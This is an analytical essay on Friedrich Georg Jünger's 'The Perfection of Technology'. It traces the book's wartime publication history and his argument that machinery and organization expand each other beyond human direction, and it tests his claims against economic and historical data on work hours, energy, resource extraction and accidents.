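# Friedrich Georg Jünger on technology as a self-expanding apparatus

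## Jünger's book and the views of technology it opposed

Friedrich Georg Jünger (1898–1977) was a German poet, novelist and essayist, and the younger brother of the better-known writer Ernst Jünger. His main work on technology is the book-length essay *Die Perfektion der Technik* ("The Perfection of Technology"), which he wrote in 1939 but could not publish until 1946. In it he argued that machines and the organization of human work drive each other's growth, that this growth as a whole serves no human purpose, and that the people who built the machines no longer direct them. This general position is called autonomous technology. It holds that technology develops by its own logic and is not, or is no longer, under human direction. On its page for the book, the publisher Klostermann ranks the essay with Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and credits Jünger with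 anticipating the modern debate on ecology, but the first reviewers were more sceptical.

### A change of mind

Jünger was a nationalist writer before he became a critic of machines. He fought in the First World War, took a doctorate in law at Leipzig and moved in 1926 to Berlin, where he wrote for the nationalist circle around his brother and the publicist Ernst Niekisch. Historians place the group in the Conservative Revolution, a loose current of right-wing writers who opposed the liberal Weimar Republic. Jünger published his first political treatise, *Aufmarsch des Nationalismus* ("The Advance of Nationalism"), the same year. Citkowska-Kimla (2017) recounts in *Pionierskość i aktualność przemyśleń Friedricha Georga Jüngera z Perfekcji techniki* that he blamed Germany's defeat on backward technology and incomplete mobilization, and wanted technology to be a tool of German imperialism.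 He assumed that human will ultimately controls the weapons it uses.

By the 1930s he had given up that belief, though the evidence conflicts on exactly when. Citkowska-Kimla dates the change to 1934, the year after Hitler came to power, when Jünger began to attack science and technology in print. But he had already written to Ernst on 11 December 1931 that he hated science and scientists and had little liking for machines, because they served to keep the bourgeois safe. His aversion to technology predates the argument he eventually made against it. In the letter he shows a soldier's contempt for comfort, while in the later book he complains of nearly the opposite, that the advance of technology leaves the worker more and more unprotected.

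Citkowska-Kimla also points to how Jünger saw technology serve the Nazi state. The evidence is his memoir *Spiegel der Jahre* (1958), which is weaker than the letter because he was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. He also came to remember his own war differently. In 1926 he had concluded from it that Germany needed more machines, but a review in The European Conservative quotes his account of Flanders, where the dead shocked him less than the "man-made transformations of whole landscapes".

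### The views he rejected

The most common view that Jünger opposed is that technology is a neutral instrument, which does good or harm depending on how people use it, so preventing harm requires better users. Jünger had once believed something close to this himself. Marchioni (2017), in *Friedrich Georg Jünger, Die Perfektion der Technik*, reads the book as denying that it would be enough to put the right people in control of technology. Jünger's reason is that machinery, unlike a hammer, needs staff, supplies and timetables, and these needs constrain whoever gives the orders. A defender of neutrality can accept this and still answer that people choose whether to build the machinery. To refute that answer, Jünger must show that people have lost this choice too.

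His brother Ernst Jünger took a bolder view in *Der Arbeiter* (*The Worker*, 1932). He described a new human type, the worker, as the *Gestalt*, or governing form, of the age, and defined technology as the way this form mobilizes the world. He thought bourgeois ideas such as progress and the dignity of the individual had to be abandoned. *Partisan Review*'s essay *Ernst Juenger* (1947) sums up the new style of life as "identification of man with the machine", with military order as the model for all organization. Marchioni classifies *The Worker* as an example of the neutral-instrument view. This seems wrong, because if technology is the way one particular human type mobilizes the world, it is hardly available to everyone for any purpose. The two views do share a confidence that someone controls technology.

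Friedrich Georg kept much of his brother's description. He too wrote of technology as a mobilization of everything that had stood still, and counted the soldier in a battle of matériel as a kind of industrial worker. But he rejected the idea that the worker was technology's master. In a passage that Marchioni quotes, he wrote that the worker does not create the world around him but is created by it. The brothers therefore disagreed less about the facts than about how to interpret them. Ernst saw people adapting themselves to the machine and took this for the start of their rule, while Friedrich Georg thought the machine had determined how they adapted.

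Jünger's remaining opponent was Karl Marx, who held in *Capital* (1867) that machinery by itself shortens labour, and lengthens the working day only in the service of capital. If so, a change of ownership could make the same machines benefit the workers. Jünger conceded part of the case. He wrote that unrestricted freedom of contract had made early factory workers slavishly dependent on their employers, and that the state had to step in. But he thought that workers who aimed to take over the machinery were wrong to expect relief from it. They understood that they depended on the owner but overlooked that they also depended on the plant. In his view, their unions and parties, which demanded discipline and organization of their own, bound them to the plant more closely.

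This reply can be checked. If Jünger is right, mechanized work should feel much the same under a private owner, a state or a cooperative, and ownership should affect wages, hours and safety only slightly compared with what stays constant. If those effects are large, much of Marx's argument still holds.

Marchioni names two older German writers, Ludwig Klages and Oswald Spengler, as sources for Jünger's ideas. Klages, a philosopher of life, had attacked modern progress in an address for a youth gathering on the Hoher Meissner hill in October 1913. He taught that the rational mind is the enemy of the soul, driven by a will to power that lays waste to living things. Jünger likewise described the reasoning mind behind the machine as insatiable. Spengler's *Man and Technics* (1931) describes an inventor who works for the joy of solving the problem and does not care whether the result helps or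 ruins anyone, and Jünger's technician is very similar. Marchioni bases the case for both influences on parallel passages, which make them plausible but do not prove them. Jünger did not follow Spengler completely, and Crew, in *Interview on F. G. Jünger*, finds an implicit rebuke to Spengler's fatalism in Jünger's book.

### From *Illusionen der Technik* to *The Failure of Technology*

Jünger wrote the essay in the spring and summer of 1939, while Ernst was writing the novel *On the Marble Cliffs* in the same place. From 1940 it circulated among the brothers' friends under the title *Illusionen der Technik* ("Illusions of Technology"). The philosopher Martin Heidegger read it in May 1942, according to Crew. The Hamburg publisher Benno Ziegler agreed to publish it, but a British air raid destroyed the first printed copies in 1942. A year later Vittorio Klostermann of Frankfurt accepted a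 revised text, now titled *Über die Perfektion der Technik*, and had 3,000 copies printed. Nearly all burned in the raid on Freiburg of 27 November 1944. Klostermann published the book in March 1946.

That chronology is Marchioni's. Citkowska-Kimla agrees on the essentials but gives the edition lost at Freiburg the book's old title, and in one place dates the book to 1944, presumably because of that printing. An enlarged German edition followed in 1949 and a much expanded one in 1953. Regnery published F. D. Wieck's English translation in 1949 as *The Failure of Technology* and reissued it in 1956, as dusan (2016) records in *Friedrich Georg Jünger*.

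Jünger's record does not fit a complete publishing ban, although some accounts say he was under a ban when he wrote the book. Citkowska-Kimla lists collections of his poems from 1937 and 1940 and books on Greek myth from 1943 and 1944. Two established publishers also had the technology book printed during the war, and 3,000 copies is an ordinary commercial run. As far as this history shows, bombing kept the book from its readers. A narrower or temporary restriction remains possible. Jünger had reason to expect trouble, because his elegy *Der Mohn* ("The Poppy"), published in a 1934 volume, attacked the National Socialists. Crew counts him among the conservative dissidents in "inner emigration", writers who stayed in Germany but withdrew inwardly from the regime.

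The long delay matters in judging Jünger's foresight because the text kept changing. Marchioni dates the edition quoted in the thesis to 1946. One quotation, from chapter 5, compares Manchester favourably with Los Alamos and with Richland, the town beside the Hanford plutonium works. The United States built its atomic sites there during the war and kept their purpose secret until August 1945, so Jünger cannot have written those lines in 1939.

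The atomic towns are probably later than the first edition as well. Dhamma's *The machine organization gives nothing* (2022) reproduces a long stretch of the English translation, in which the passage on Manchester goes straight on to smoke and poisoned water without mentioning atomic towns. Most likely, Jünger added them for the 1953 edition and Marchioni worked from a later printing. The preface may also be later. In the Polish translation that Citkowska-Kimla discusses, Jünger expresses surprise at the confidence in machines he encountered after the book appeared, so he wrote at least that part after publication.

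The English and German texts also differ in their argument. In the English, Jünger writes that there "can be no talk of riches produced by technology" and that what really happens is growing consumption. In the German that Marchioni quotes, he still denies that technology creates riches, but adds that it brings them to us, processed and ready for use. Either Wieck left out this considerable concession or Jünger added it later, perhaps with his critics in mind.

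A prediction that appears only in the expanded German text therefore doesn't show what Jünger saw before the war, and even the 1946 text had been revised in 1943. The chapter numbers in Marchioni come from the German edition used there and may not match the English, so searching for a passage by its wording is safer.

### Apparatus, technician and perfection

Jünger used "apparatus" (*Apparatur*) in a special sense, to mean the whole connected stock of machines, plants and networks, as opposed to single tools. It includes power stations, factories, railways, cars and aircraft. He contrasted it with Aristotle's idea of technique, which starts from the craftsman and what he holds in his hand. Using this distinction, Jünger could grant that a machine saves labour where it stands and still deny that the apparatus as a whole does.

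The European Conservative considers this breadth a strength, since an essay about technology as such does not go out of date with its examples. But the breadth also makes it hard to say what would count against the theory, because almost any modern misfortune can serve as evidence for a concept that covers nearly everything modern.

Jünger described the technician as a human type who seeks the best functioning of the apparatus, regardless of who profits or suffers from it. He contrasted this type with the economist, who asks whether a process pays. The technician "will ruin even a profitable enterprise" that resists technical improvement. Jünger's historical example is the mechanical loom. Its inventors drove weavers from the hand loom into the factory, but he thought they had no wish to enrich the factory owner; they wanted a better loom and accepted the consequences. His modern example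 is the car. The technician perfects it and would like every adult to own one, but never asks whether that would make a country better off, because the question leads beyond technology.

Real engineers do ask such questions, and firms do cancel elegant projects that lose money. Jünger could answer that he described the technician only "insofar as he thinks as a technician". This qualification protects his portrait from counterexamples but makes it slightly less informative about real engineers. His larger claim depends on whether people who think this way usually prevail over those who count costs or weigh consequences, which remains an open question. Jünger believed that they did, and increasingly so, because the technician determines the form of the work and the economist has to adapt to it.

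Law & Liberty's *Glass Bees in a Vanishing Garden* explains that the German word *Perfektion* conveys the completion of a process, whereas the English "perfection" suggests excellence. Jünger did not mean it as praise. He defined it as the state in which technical thinking "reaches those limits which are set by its own methods". He thought that hand tools had reached this state long ago. People can still make scythes, for example, but there is little left to invent about them. He expected the same of technology as a whole and regarded endless progress as an empty idea. He did not expect the finished state to be pleasant, since the apparatus would consume the most when it was most powerful.

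The English title therefore suggests the opposite of the German one. *The Failure of Technology* leads readers to expect machines that break down or fall short, while Jünger worried about machines that work better every year. The subtitle of Wieck's edition, *Perfection Without Purpose*, partly corrects this impression. In Jünger's account, the hope that people attach to the machines fails, and his discarded first title, *Illusionen der Technik*, described this most plainly.

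## How machines and organization make each other grow

Jünger's argument that machines and organization drive each other's growth is scattered over the first half of the book, and he never sets it out as a proof. Put in order, its steps lead from a single self-acting machine to a whole society that nobody directs.

### Automata and their crews

Jünger calls a machine an automaton if it repeats its function by itself, as a gramophone plays the same piece each time, whereas a tool works only while someone handles it. He counts trains, motor ships, cars and aircraft as automata, along with guns, vending machines and the public supply of light, water and heat. A factory becomes an automaton when a mechanism carries out the whole process and the worker only watches over it, and it often makes other automata. In a passage that Marchioni quotes, Jünger equates technical progress with an increase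 in automata of all kinds. This first step in his argument is largely a definition, and it leaves out advances such as a new drug or a better alloy.

Jünger called this uniform, self-acting repetition automatism, and he thought it spread from machines to people. (The French sociologist Jacques Ellul later used the word differently, for the way the most efficient method seems to select itself.) One example is the clock, which Jünger considered the first really successful automaton. People use clocks to regulate time and end up having to follow them.

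Jünger's second step was to argue that a machine runs without disturbance only if the people who operate it repeat their movements as uniformly as it does. He compared the machine to a rigid prosthesis, which affects how the worker moves without making him a robot. He used "organization" in a restricted sense, to mean all the effects that the development of machinery has on how people are arranged and set to work. His example is a 30,000-ton diesel motor ship, whose size, layout and equipment determine how the crew must divide the work. A new owner would have to divide it in much the same way.

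The example of the ship shows that machines constrain people, but not that machinery must grow, since a well-crewed ship can sail for thirty years without anyone needing a second one. This kind of constraint also existed before automata. Sailing warships carried hundreds of men drilled to fixed stations, and Marchioni quotes a passage in which Horkheimer and Adorno compare the modern worker to rowers who may not speak and all keep the same rhythm. A galley has no engine, so command and the need to pull together can produce uniform movement without machinery of that kind.

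Automation can also shrink a crew. The largest container ships today are several times the size of Jünger's motor ship and sail with about two dozen people. Jünger could reply that the organization has moved ashore, to the terminals and scheduling offices, and he might be right. But that would be a claim about the entire apparatus, which is much harder to measure than the crew of a ship.

Jünger cited accidents as evidence that people and automata fit together badly, in a passage that varapanno reproduces in *His failure to control his automaton with automatic regularity* (2022). Because inventors had not managed to eliminate accidents, he concluded that accidents must come from a basic discrepancy between operator and mechanism. In his view, they happen when the operator tires, falls asleep or thinks of something else, and so stops acting like a part of the machine. He expected accidents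 to multiply with mechanization until they far exceeded the casualties of war. In absolute numbers he has a case, since road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, which is more than wars kill in most years. But in the United States, deaths per mile driven have fallen by roughly nine-tenths since the 1930s. Licensing and speed limits, which are organization in his sense, account for part of the fall. Engineers also adapted the machine to the person, a possibility Jünger hardly considered, by building cars and roads that make a driver's lapse less dangerous.

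He also cited the *Titanic*, though the cause of the wreck fits his theory badly. Jünger's explanation depends on someone departing from routine, but the British inquiry of 1912 found that the captain had kept up his speed near the ice because liners commonly did so in clear weather. The aftermath fits much better, because the wreck led to more organization across the North Atlantic. In 1914 governments agreed on lifeboat places for everyone aboard, continuous radio watches on large ships and a patrol to look for ice.

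### Joining the network

People who never work at a machine still depend on the apparatus as users. Jünger wrote that anyone who installs a telephone or radio acquires a useful object and also joins a large, centrally run organization. The same is true of gas, water, heating and electricity. The European Conservative quotes his description of the house as a "machine for living", whose inhabitants suffer from every disturbance in its supply. Traffic rules reduce a pedestrian to a passer-by, or to an obstacle if he disobeys them.

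Jünger treated connections to centrally run systems such as radio, telephone and water as the same kind of membership, which exaggerates how much some of them governed people's lives. In Germany in 1939, the state controlled what every radio station broadcast, while a telephone exchange connects callers without deciding what they talk about. Households also depended on these systems to different degrees. A household that switched off the radio lost some news and music, but one without water could not stay in the house.

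Even so, this step explains growth better than the example of the ship does. Each new telephone subscriber makes the network more useful to existing subscribers and puts those who stay out at a greater disadvantage. Economists call this a network effect. More subscribers then require more lines, exchanges and staff. Jünger described only the dependence, and his argument at this point doesn't explain why a network that constrains its members would also keep gaining new ones. The network effect provides a reason.

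### Whales, trout and besieged cities

Jünger thought that organization always extends to what is not yet organized, above all untapped natural resources, and that it grows stricter as these run out. His main example is whaling. As the hunters become better equipped, fewer whales remain, and the hunt has to be regulated more closely. Likewise, only the owner of a trout stream may fish it, and he has to restock it. Jünger concluded that an elaborate organization is a sign of scarcity, and that its most striking feature is that it distributes poverty. He thought this pattern was sharpest in besieged cities, blockaded countries and ships that run short of food and drinking water. In his view, the organization finally collapses when nothing is left to distribute.

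By this point the meaning of organization has shifted. Jünger defined it as an effect of machinery, but besieged cities rationed bread long before there were engines. Whaling raises the same difficulty. According to the environmental website Resilience, whalers worked with sail, oar, harpoon and lance until the mid-nineteenth century, yet they depleted whales around the world because of how the industry organized its ocean-going fleets. The usual account explains the American industry's growth by rising demand for oil and whalebone, and its decline to some forty vessels in the early 1900s by falling demand and overhunting.

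Machinery made the hunt far more destructive, which agrees with Jünger. With steam catchers and explosive harpoons, and later with factory ships, crews could kill the fast blue and fin whales that had outrun the rowing boats. But Jünger was mistaken to treat the whaling fleet and the rules limiting its catch as the same thing because both go with scarcity. The fleet uses up the whales, while the rules are meant to preserve them, just as the owner of the stream replaces the trout he takes. Jünger called using up a resource without maintaining it pillage (*Raubbau*), and restocking is the opposite. Since 1986 an international moratorium has stopped most commercial whaling, and several humpback populations have recovered strongly. Jünger was right that organization would tighten as the whales disappeared, but it ended most of the hunting before they ran out.

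### From organization back to machinery

Machinery leads to organization, but the two make each other grow only if organization also leads to more machinery. Jünger suggested two ways in which it does.

The division of labour is one way that machines and organization make each other grow. Marchioni quotes Jünger as arguing that when a planner splits work into separate functions, the work loses its connection with the person who does it. The worker becomes more mobile and therefore easier to organize, because a manager can put him anywhere in the plan, even against his will. A task that anyone can do in the same way is also easier for an engineer to mechanize. In 1776, Adam Smith had already traced many inventions to the division of labour, though he welcomed the result.

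Machines and organization also make each other grow through scarcity. In the excerpt that Dhamma reproduces, Jünger writes that technology devours the resources it depends on and so comes "again and again" to a point where it must improve its equipment. He thought that shortages lead to new inventions, and that the usual explanation, that new inventions make old machines obsolete, confuses cause and effect.

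Both of these explain why more machinery is possible or useful, but neither makes it inevitable. Clothing firms divided sewing into small repetitive tasks long ago, but many still employ people at sewing machines because wages are low where they produce. A shortage of oil may lead to better drilling, but it may also lead people to drive less. Machinery and organization keep expanding each other only if someone wants the new machines enough to pay for them.

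### The technician and the competitor

Jünger's best-known explanation for the apparatus's growth is the technician's drive to perfect it regardless of profit. He argued that technicians once depended on businessmen, but that businessmen came to depend on technicians as their businesses began to rely on technical rationalization. He saw the same reversal in science, where researchers became employees of industrial laboratories. The more willingly they served technology, the better their disciplines did.

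In the chapter that *FG Jünger on Forms of Wealth and Technical Impoverishment* (2021) reproduces, Jünger writes that the apparatus grows from the technician's urge for power and "just as much" from want. He regarded every rationalization as a response to something lacking.

Still, neither motive explains how the technician gets his way. Jünger says that the technician ruins manufacturers with inventions that no one could foresee. But a new loom threatens a manufacturer only when a rival buys it for profit and sells cloth more cheaply, so Jünger's example depends on competition. Citkowska-Kimla compares his remark that one invention effortlessly ruins another with "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and methods drive out old ones. In Schumpeter's theory, entrepreneurs and their competitors do the destroying, though engineers supply many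 of the means.

Jünger came close to this explanation himself. He attributed industry's most prosperous periods to the head start in mechanization that a few European nations had gained, and he said that this advantage shrank as technical thinking spread around the world. He was in effect describing a competition in which every lead is temporary, and states take part in it as well as firms. As a young nationalist, Jünger had blamed Germany's defeat in 1918 on inferior technology. A government that believes this about its last war will mechanize before the next one, regardless of what its engineers enjoy doing.

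Competition therefore explains the growth better than the technician's character does. It also explains why the technician so often prevails over the accountant, who can refuse an expensive new machine only while competitors refuse it too. Jünger could accept this explanation and keep more of his argument than one might expect, because no single firm or state in such a race can safely stop. But he would have to give up the idea that technical thinking itself causes the growth. If rivalry drives the growth, then the growth should slow wherever there is no serious rival or where rivals reach an agreement they can enforce.

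### Workers, owners and the state

Jünger called the labour movement a movement of protest, but he argued that it takes its energy from the great industrial works, noting that it remains weak where mechanized work is rare. The European Conservative quotes him as writing that workers who unite "unwillingly fulfill a condition of technical progress", namely that everything must be organized. A disciplined union, unlike a crowd, can negotiate with an employer about shifts and staffing.

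Unions have sometimes used the same discipline to keep machines out. For years the London print unions stopped journalists at national newspapers from typing their copy straight into a computer. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his papers to a new plant at Wapping and dismissed the printers, and other publishers soon changed over too. The unions had delayed the change for years, which Jünger's account does not lead us to expect, but here too competition ended their resistance once one proprietor had broken away.

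In Jünger's view, the state has no more choice than the workers do, and must compel people by law to organize as the apparatus expands. He wrote this in a country whose government had destroyed the free unions in 1933 and enrolled workers in its own German Labour Front, so he may have mistaken a feature of dictatorship for a feature of technology. Britain and the United States were just as industrial and had no such body. Compulsory social insurance supports his claim better, since Germany introduced it for factory workers in the 1880s and industrial countries with very different governments followed.

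Jünger concluded that it makes no difference whether capitalists, workers or the state control the apparatus. In the chapter on wealth he applied this claim to poverty, which he thought would remain under any owner. Elsewhere he extended it to the exploitation of workers, and remarked that socialists are indignant about this "only so long as" they are in opposition. Soviet experience supports his view to a considerable degree. Soviet planners modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on the United States Steel plant at Gary, Indiana, and a blast furnace needs round-the-clock shifts under any political system.

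Soviet history also helps to separate the effect of engineers' drive to improve machines from the effect of competition. Stalin was reasoning as a competitor in 1931 when he told industrial managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced nations and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. But civilian factories had no rivals within the Soviet economy, and their managers often avoided new methods because any interruption endangered the year's plan. Soviet engineers presumably liked better machines as much as American engineers did, yet civilian industry innovated less eagerly than the arms industry, which suggests that the engineers' drive was not enough.

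Jünger added that the technical age excels at producing organizations but cannot found institutions. He does not define the difference in the passages that Marchioni quotes. He seems to mean that an organization exists to perform a function and lasts as long as the apparatus needs it, while an institution, such as a court or a church, has an authority of its own. The remark fits his view that "the technician is no statesman". The European Conservative explains this view by saying that a statesman reconciles competing goods, while the technician eliminates whatever competes with efficiency. But industrial countries have founded public health services and constitutional courts that many citizens would defend for their own sake. Jünger could classify these as mere organizations, but without a definition nobody could tell whether he was right.

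### Who surveys the whole?

In Jünger's view, owners, unions and governments all adapt to the apparatus, and no one else understands it well enough to guide it either. Surveying the whole development would take an independence of mind that he thought no specialist could have, since every specialist works for some technical organization. The apparatus also trains specialists, because specialization is one of the principles by which it organizes work.

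No one surveys the whole, but this proves less than Jünger wanted. No one surveys an entire economy either, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no one needs to, because people learn what they must know about conditions elsewhere from prices. People can also control part of a system without understanding all of it, as a city does when it closes a street to cars.

Jünger had an answer to optimism like Hayek's. He called it a serious error to assume that a process of ordering is at work that does more than regulate its own expansion. He argued that anyone who believes in such a process must prove it, and that observing that machinery promotes organization, or the reverse, proves nothing because it is a tautology. This is a good point, and it also applies to his own theory, because the fact that machinery and organization promote each other does not show whether they serve people.

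### What it means to say that technology strives

Jünger often wrote as if technology had wishes. In his chapter on money, which Marchioni quotes, he says that advancing technology can have no interest in a stable currency and interferes with money in order to shake its stability. This is absurd if taken literally, but he also gives an ordinary explanation: the technical organization comes to need more money than sound public finance can provide. In other words, governments and firms want more plant and weapons than they can pay for, and this destabilizes the currency. Most of his sentences about what machinery demands or devours can likewise be restated in terms of the motives of engineers, investors, officials and customers. Crew describes the perfect automatism of the beehive as the "undeclared goal" of the machine world in Jünger's book. That description can be accurate even if no one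 holds the goal, since it can refer to the direction in which many separate decisions lead.

When Jünger says that the apparatus "has its own laws", he means that a machine, once in use, imposes conditions that no one chose or can waive. A railway company can change its owner and its prices, but it cannot run two trains on the same stretch of track at once. Such laws are real and hold whatever people's motives are. They limit how people can run a railway, but they don't determine whether people build another.

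Jünger went further when he wrote that in an accident, suppressed elemental forces break loose and "wreak their vengeance" on the operator and the machine. He found the name of the *Titanic* symbolic, and a few years later he published a book on the Titans of Greek myth. He seems to have believed that nature resists being subjugated, and his language here is not shorthand for human motives or for the requirements of a machine. No accident record could confirm or refute this belief.

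## Whether the growth serves human needs

Jünger argued that the apparatus does not serve human needs, because it leaves people with more work and no more wealth and uses up the resources they live on. He had to show this separately from his claim that nobody directs the apparatus, since an undirected apparatus could still do people good.

### Purpose in the part and in the whole

Jünger accepted that machines have purposes. In a chapter that Marchioni quotes, he wrote that cause and purpose are inseparable in any apparatus. An engineer can explain what a carburettor or a car is for, but Jünger's technician never asks whether every adult should own a car. Jünger remarked that everyone had heard how joyfully the public welcomed the idea. German readers in 1939 would have thought of the Nazi savings scheme for a "people's car". More than 300,000 people joined it, and none had received a car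 by the end of the war.

Jünger's question is a good one because the benefits to individual buyers don't simply add up. A driver on an empty road saves time. When everyone drives, they slow each other down, and shops and employers move to places that only drivers can easily reach. Someone without a car may then be worse off than before cars existed, and may buy one to meet a need that other people's cars created. High sales therefore don't show that cars have made the country better off. Still, people outside engineering can ask Jünger's question and act on the answer. Singapore, for example, has limited the number of cars since 1990 by auctioning permits to own one.

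The lack of an overall purpose is not a fault in itself. Arguing against Kant's search for purposes in nature, Jünger wrote that no intellect in the world can discover what purpose a nightingale or a lily has, and he did not think less of the nightingale for that. But technology, unlike a nightingale, requires the work of millions of people. Jünger compared it to a giant treadmill on which people toil in vain, so his complaint depends on what they give up for the apparatus and what they get in return.

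The European Conservative reads Jünger as saying that a shorter working week or a higher standard of living, even if real, would be incidental to technology, which aims only at its own perfection. That may be true, but whether these benefits are incidental matters little to the people who receive them.

Jünger also warned against expecting machines to make people better. In his view, a novelist who imagines moving streets and meals that cook themselves becomes a utopian only when he adds that people in such cities know no envy or murder and need no police. Few would disagree with this warning today. But Jünger also denied that machines provide free time and material comfort, which they might be able to provide.

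### Hours of work

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually need to work only three hours a day. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, explains that Keynes saw machines as a means of meeting material needs so that people would be free to choose a good life. Jünger rejected this hope. He argued that total work constantly increases, because every machine is the product of much earlier work and then needs people to tend and repair it. He thought the work a machine saves moves to places where people still work by hand.

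His claim concerns total hours, while the usual reply cites hours per worker. Rounded estimates for the United States show how much the choice matters:

| United States | 1870 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per worker per year | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| People in work | 13 million | 161 million |
| Total hours per year | 39 billion | 290 billion |
| Hours per inhabitant per year | 1,000 | 850 |

Total hours have risen more than sevenfold, as Jünger's claim implies, but mostly because of population growth, which would have raised the total without any machines. The total also doesn't always rise. People in Germany worked about 61 billion hours in 2024, nearly the same as in 1991, while output grew by more than a third. Jünger could reply that Germans now import clothes and electronics that people elsewhere spend long hours making. The world total has certainly grown, since about three and a half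 billion people are in work today, well over the world's entire population in 1939.

Hours per inhabitant are a better measure of whether machines have relieved people of work. The American figure has fallen by only about 15 per cent in a century and a half. The fall is small largely because many more women now have paid jobs, and the figures leave out the unpaid work that many of them would once have done at home. The economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis included housework and schooling in their estimates for the twentieth century, and found that leisure per person had grown by only four or five hours a week, which is much closer to what Jünger expected than to what Keynes did.

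But Jünger's explanation is wrong. If building and tending machines took more work than the machines saved, output per hour would fall across the economy, because the total counts the hours of machine builders and mechanics. In the United States, output per hour has risen more than tenfold since 1870. Machines do save labour, but people have taken most of the gain as more goods instead of more free time. Keynes had seen part of the reason. He thought people could satisfy their basic needs, but their desire to be better off than others might have no limit.

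Jünger would not have counted every free hour as leisure. He wrote that exhausted workers get only the "meagre" holidays they need to keep working, and that machines shape even these. At the Munich Oktoberfest he noticed the mechanical swings and music, and missed the improvisation of older festivals. He considered sport a reaction to mechanized city life, and observed that farmers, foresters and fishermen took little part in it. His remark about holidays has dated badly, since most German employees now have about six weeks of paid leave and later draw a pension for around twenty years. His dislike of fairground rides is better evidence of his own taste than of whether visitors enjoyed them.

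### Wealth and energy

Jünger argues mainly from physics that technology creates no wealth. In the translation Dhamma reproduces, he says that even the smallest mechanical process uses more energy than it produces, and asks how the sum of such processes could create abundance.

A power station that burns fuel containing 100 units of energy might deliver 40 units of electricity and lose the other 60 as heat. Jünger is right about the loss, but a household can't run a refrigerator on coal. It could also use the electricity to drive a heat pump, which draws heat from the air outside and delivers about three units indoors for every unit of electricity. The 40 units would then provide about 120 units of heat, more than the household could get by burning the fuel in a perfect stove.

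A power plant can therefore lose energy while producing something more useful. Suppose customers are willing to pay 50 for the electricity, while the fuel costs 20 and wages and equipment cost 15. The plant then creates 15 in value. Jünger could still be right that it makes people poorer if its smoke does more than 15 in damage, or if the fuel price does not reflect what later generations will lose, but the energy balance alone would not prove it.

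Jünger contrasted the "hungry" look of factories with his favourite image of abundance, vineyards and orchards, whose fertility he found cheering. But crops typically store only about one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so an orchard wastes a far larger share of its energy than a power station does. The orchard's advantage is that it runs on sunlight, which arrives every day, rather than on coal, which can be burnt only once.

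Jünger also distinguished wealth as something a person *is* from wealth as something a person *has*, and regarded the first as a kind of rank that does not depend on possessions. He wrote that only poverty can enrich itself. Skidelsky estimates that average real income in rich countries has risen roughly fivefold since 1930, but on Jünger's definition factories cannot create wealth whatever they produce. Income figures therefore cannot refute this claim, but it does little to show whether people have what they need.

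Jünger made one forecast about a basic need. He wrote that technical progress restricted people's diets and that food was becoming scarcer. He took calorie tables as a sign that technicians wanted to calculate the least food a person could survive on. Germans already had trouble buying butter and fats when he wrote this, but his forecast was wrong. The world's population has more than tripled since 1939, yet the average food supply per person has grown by about a third since 1961. About 670 million people still went hungry in 2024.

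Jünger also paid little attention to health. In the late 1930s about 60 of every 1,000 babies born in Germany died before their first birthday, compared with about three today. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics account for much of this improvement, and all depend on the apparatus.

### Pillage

Jünger was more convincing when he asked how long such gains could last. He called artificial fertilizer a technical advance that also resulted from a "calamitous deficiency", because without it people could no longer feed themselves. Roughly half the world's population now eats food grown with nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make mostly from natural gas and coal.

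Jünger took his standard from the good householder, who lives on what his land yields and keeps it in good condition. Pillage, by contrast, uses up the land itself. "Use without care is robbery," he wrote. By this standard, most of what economists call production is consumption, since even a profitable mine has less ore each year.

Jünger added that rational methods speed up the process. He wrote that a machine with three times the output of an earlier model also consumes correspondingly more. That is true of a drill that extracts three times as much oil, but not of an engine that does three times as much work with the same fuel. For engines, the argument needs a further step. The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it and burned more coal in total.

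Extraction figures mostly support Jünger. The United Nations estimates that the world's annual extraction of materials more than tripled, from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to more than 106 billion in 2024. Economic output grew even faster, so each unit of output now requires less material. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world would use about 8.85 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, a record and around five times as much as when Jünger wrote. Not all extraction is pillage, since the materials total includes harvested crops, which grow again, and sand and gravel, which are scarce only in some places.

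Copper shows why extraction is not the same as exhaustion. Miners have dug up more than 400 million tonnes since the mid-1990s, yet the US Geological Survey's estimate of world reserves has roughly tripled, to about 980 million tonnes. Reserves are the part of a deposit that companies know about and can mine at a profit, so exploration and better methods increase them. But companies increasingly mine poorer ores, which require more rock and energy per tonne of metal. Jünger described a very similar process, in which shortages force technicians to improve their equipment.

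Britain offers a clearer counterexample. Jünger named Manchester as a symbol of the age of steam. British coal use peaked in 1956 at more than 220 million tonnes a year and has since fallen by about 99 per cent, though plenty of coal remains in the ground. Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. Gas replaced much of the coal, which only moved the pillage to gas fields, but Britain increasingly uses wind and sunlight, which are not depleted by use. Worldwide, renewable sources generated more electricity than coal in the first half of 2025. Turbines and panels still need mined metals, so this change reduces the problem but does not remove it.

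Jünger also saw signs of pillage in what the apparatus leaves behind. He thought that archaeologists digging in Manchester, Essen or Pittsburgh in two thousand years would find very little, because nothing the factories made would last. In a 1965 lecture, *Wachstum und Planung* ("Growth and Planning"), he took nearly the opposite view, which has held up much better. He described modern waste as poisonous, hard to remove and present everywhere, and listed plastics and packaging among its components.

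Jünger thought technology consumed people as well as other resources. His most concrete evidence was accidents, which he believed happen when people fail to behave like machines. In the passage that varapanno reproduces, he adds that the law then punishes the operator for this failure. Criminal courts do sometimes punish negligent drivers, but German accident insurance had paid injured workers regardless of fault since the 1880s. Work has also become much safer in rich countries. About 61 of every 100,000 American workers died in workplace accidents in 1913, compared with three or four today.

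Disease supports Jünger's idea better than accidents do. The International Labour Organization estimates that nearly three million people die each year because of their work, almost nine-tenths of them from disease. A worker who breathes in dust or chemicals for thirty years may operate the machine exactly as required and still die from the exposure.

### The end Jünger expected

In a late chapter that Marchioni quotes, Jünger described the completion of technology as pillage organized across the whole planet and carried out in the most rational way. He believed this end was near because technical progress was so fast. Speed is weak evidence for a nearby limit, and he was wrong about the timing at least, since engineers are still inventing more than eighty years later.

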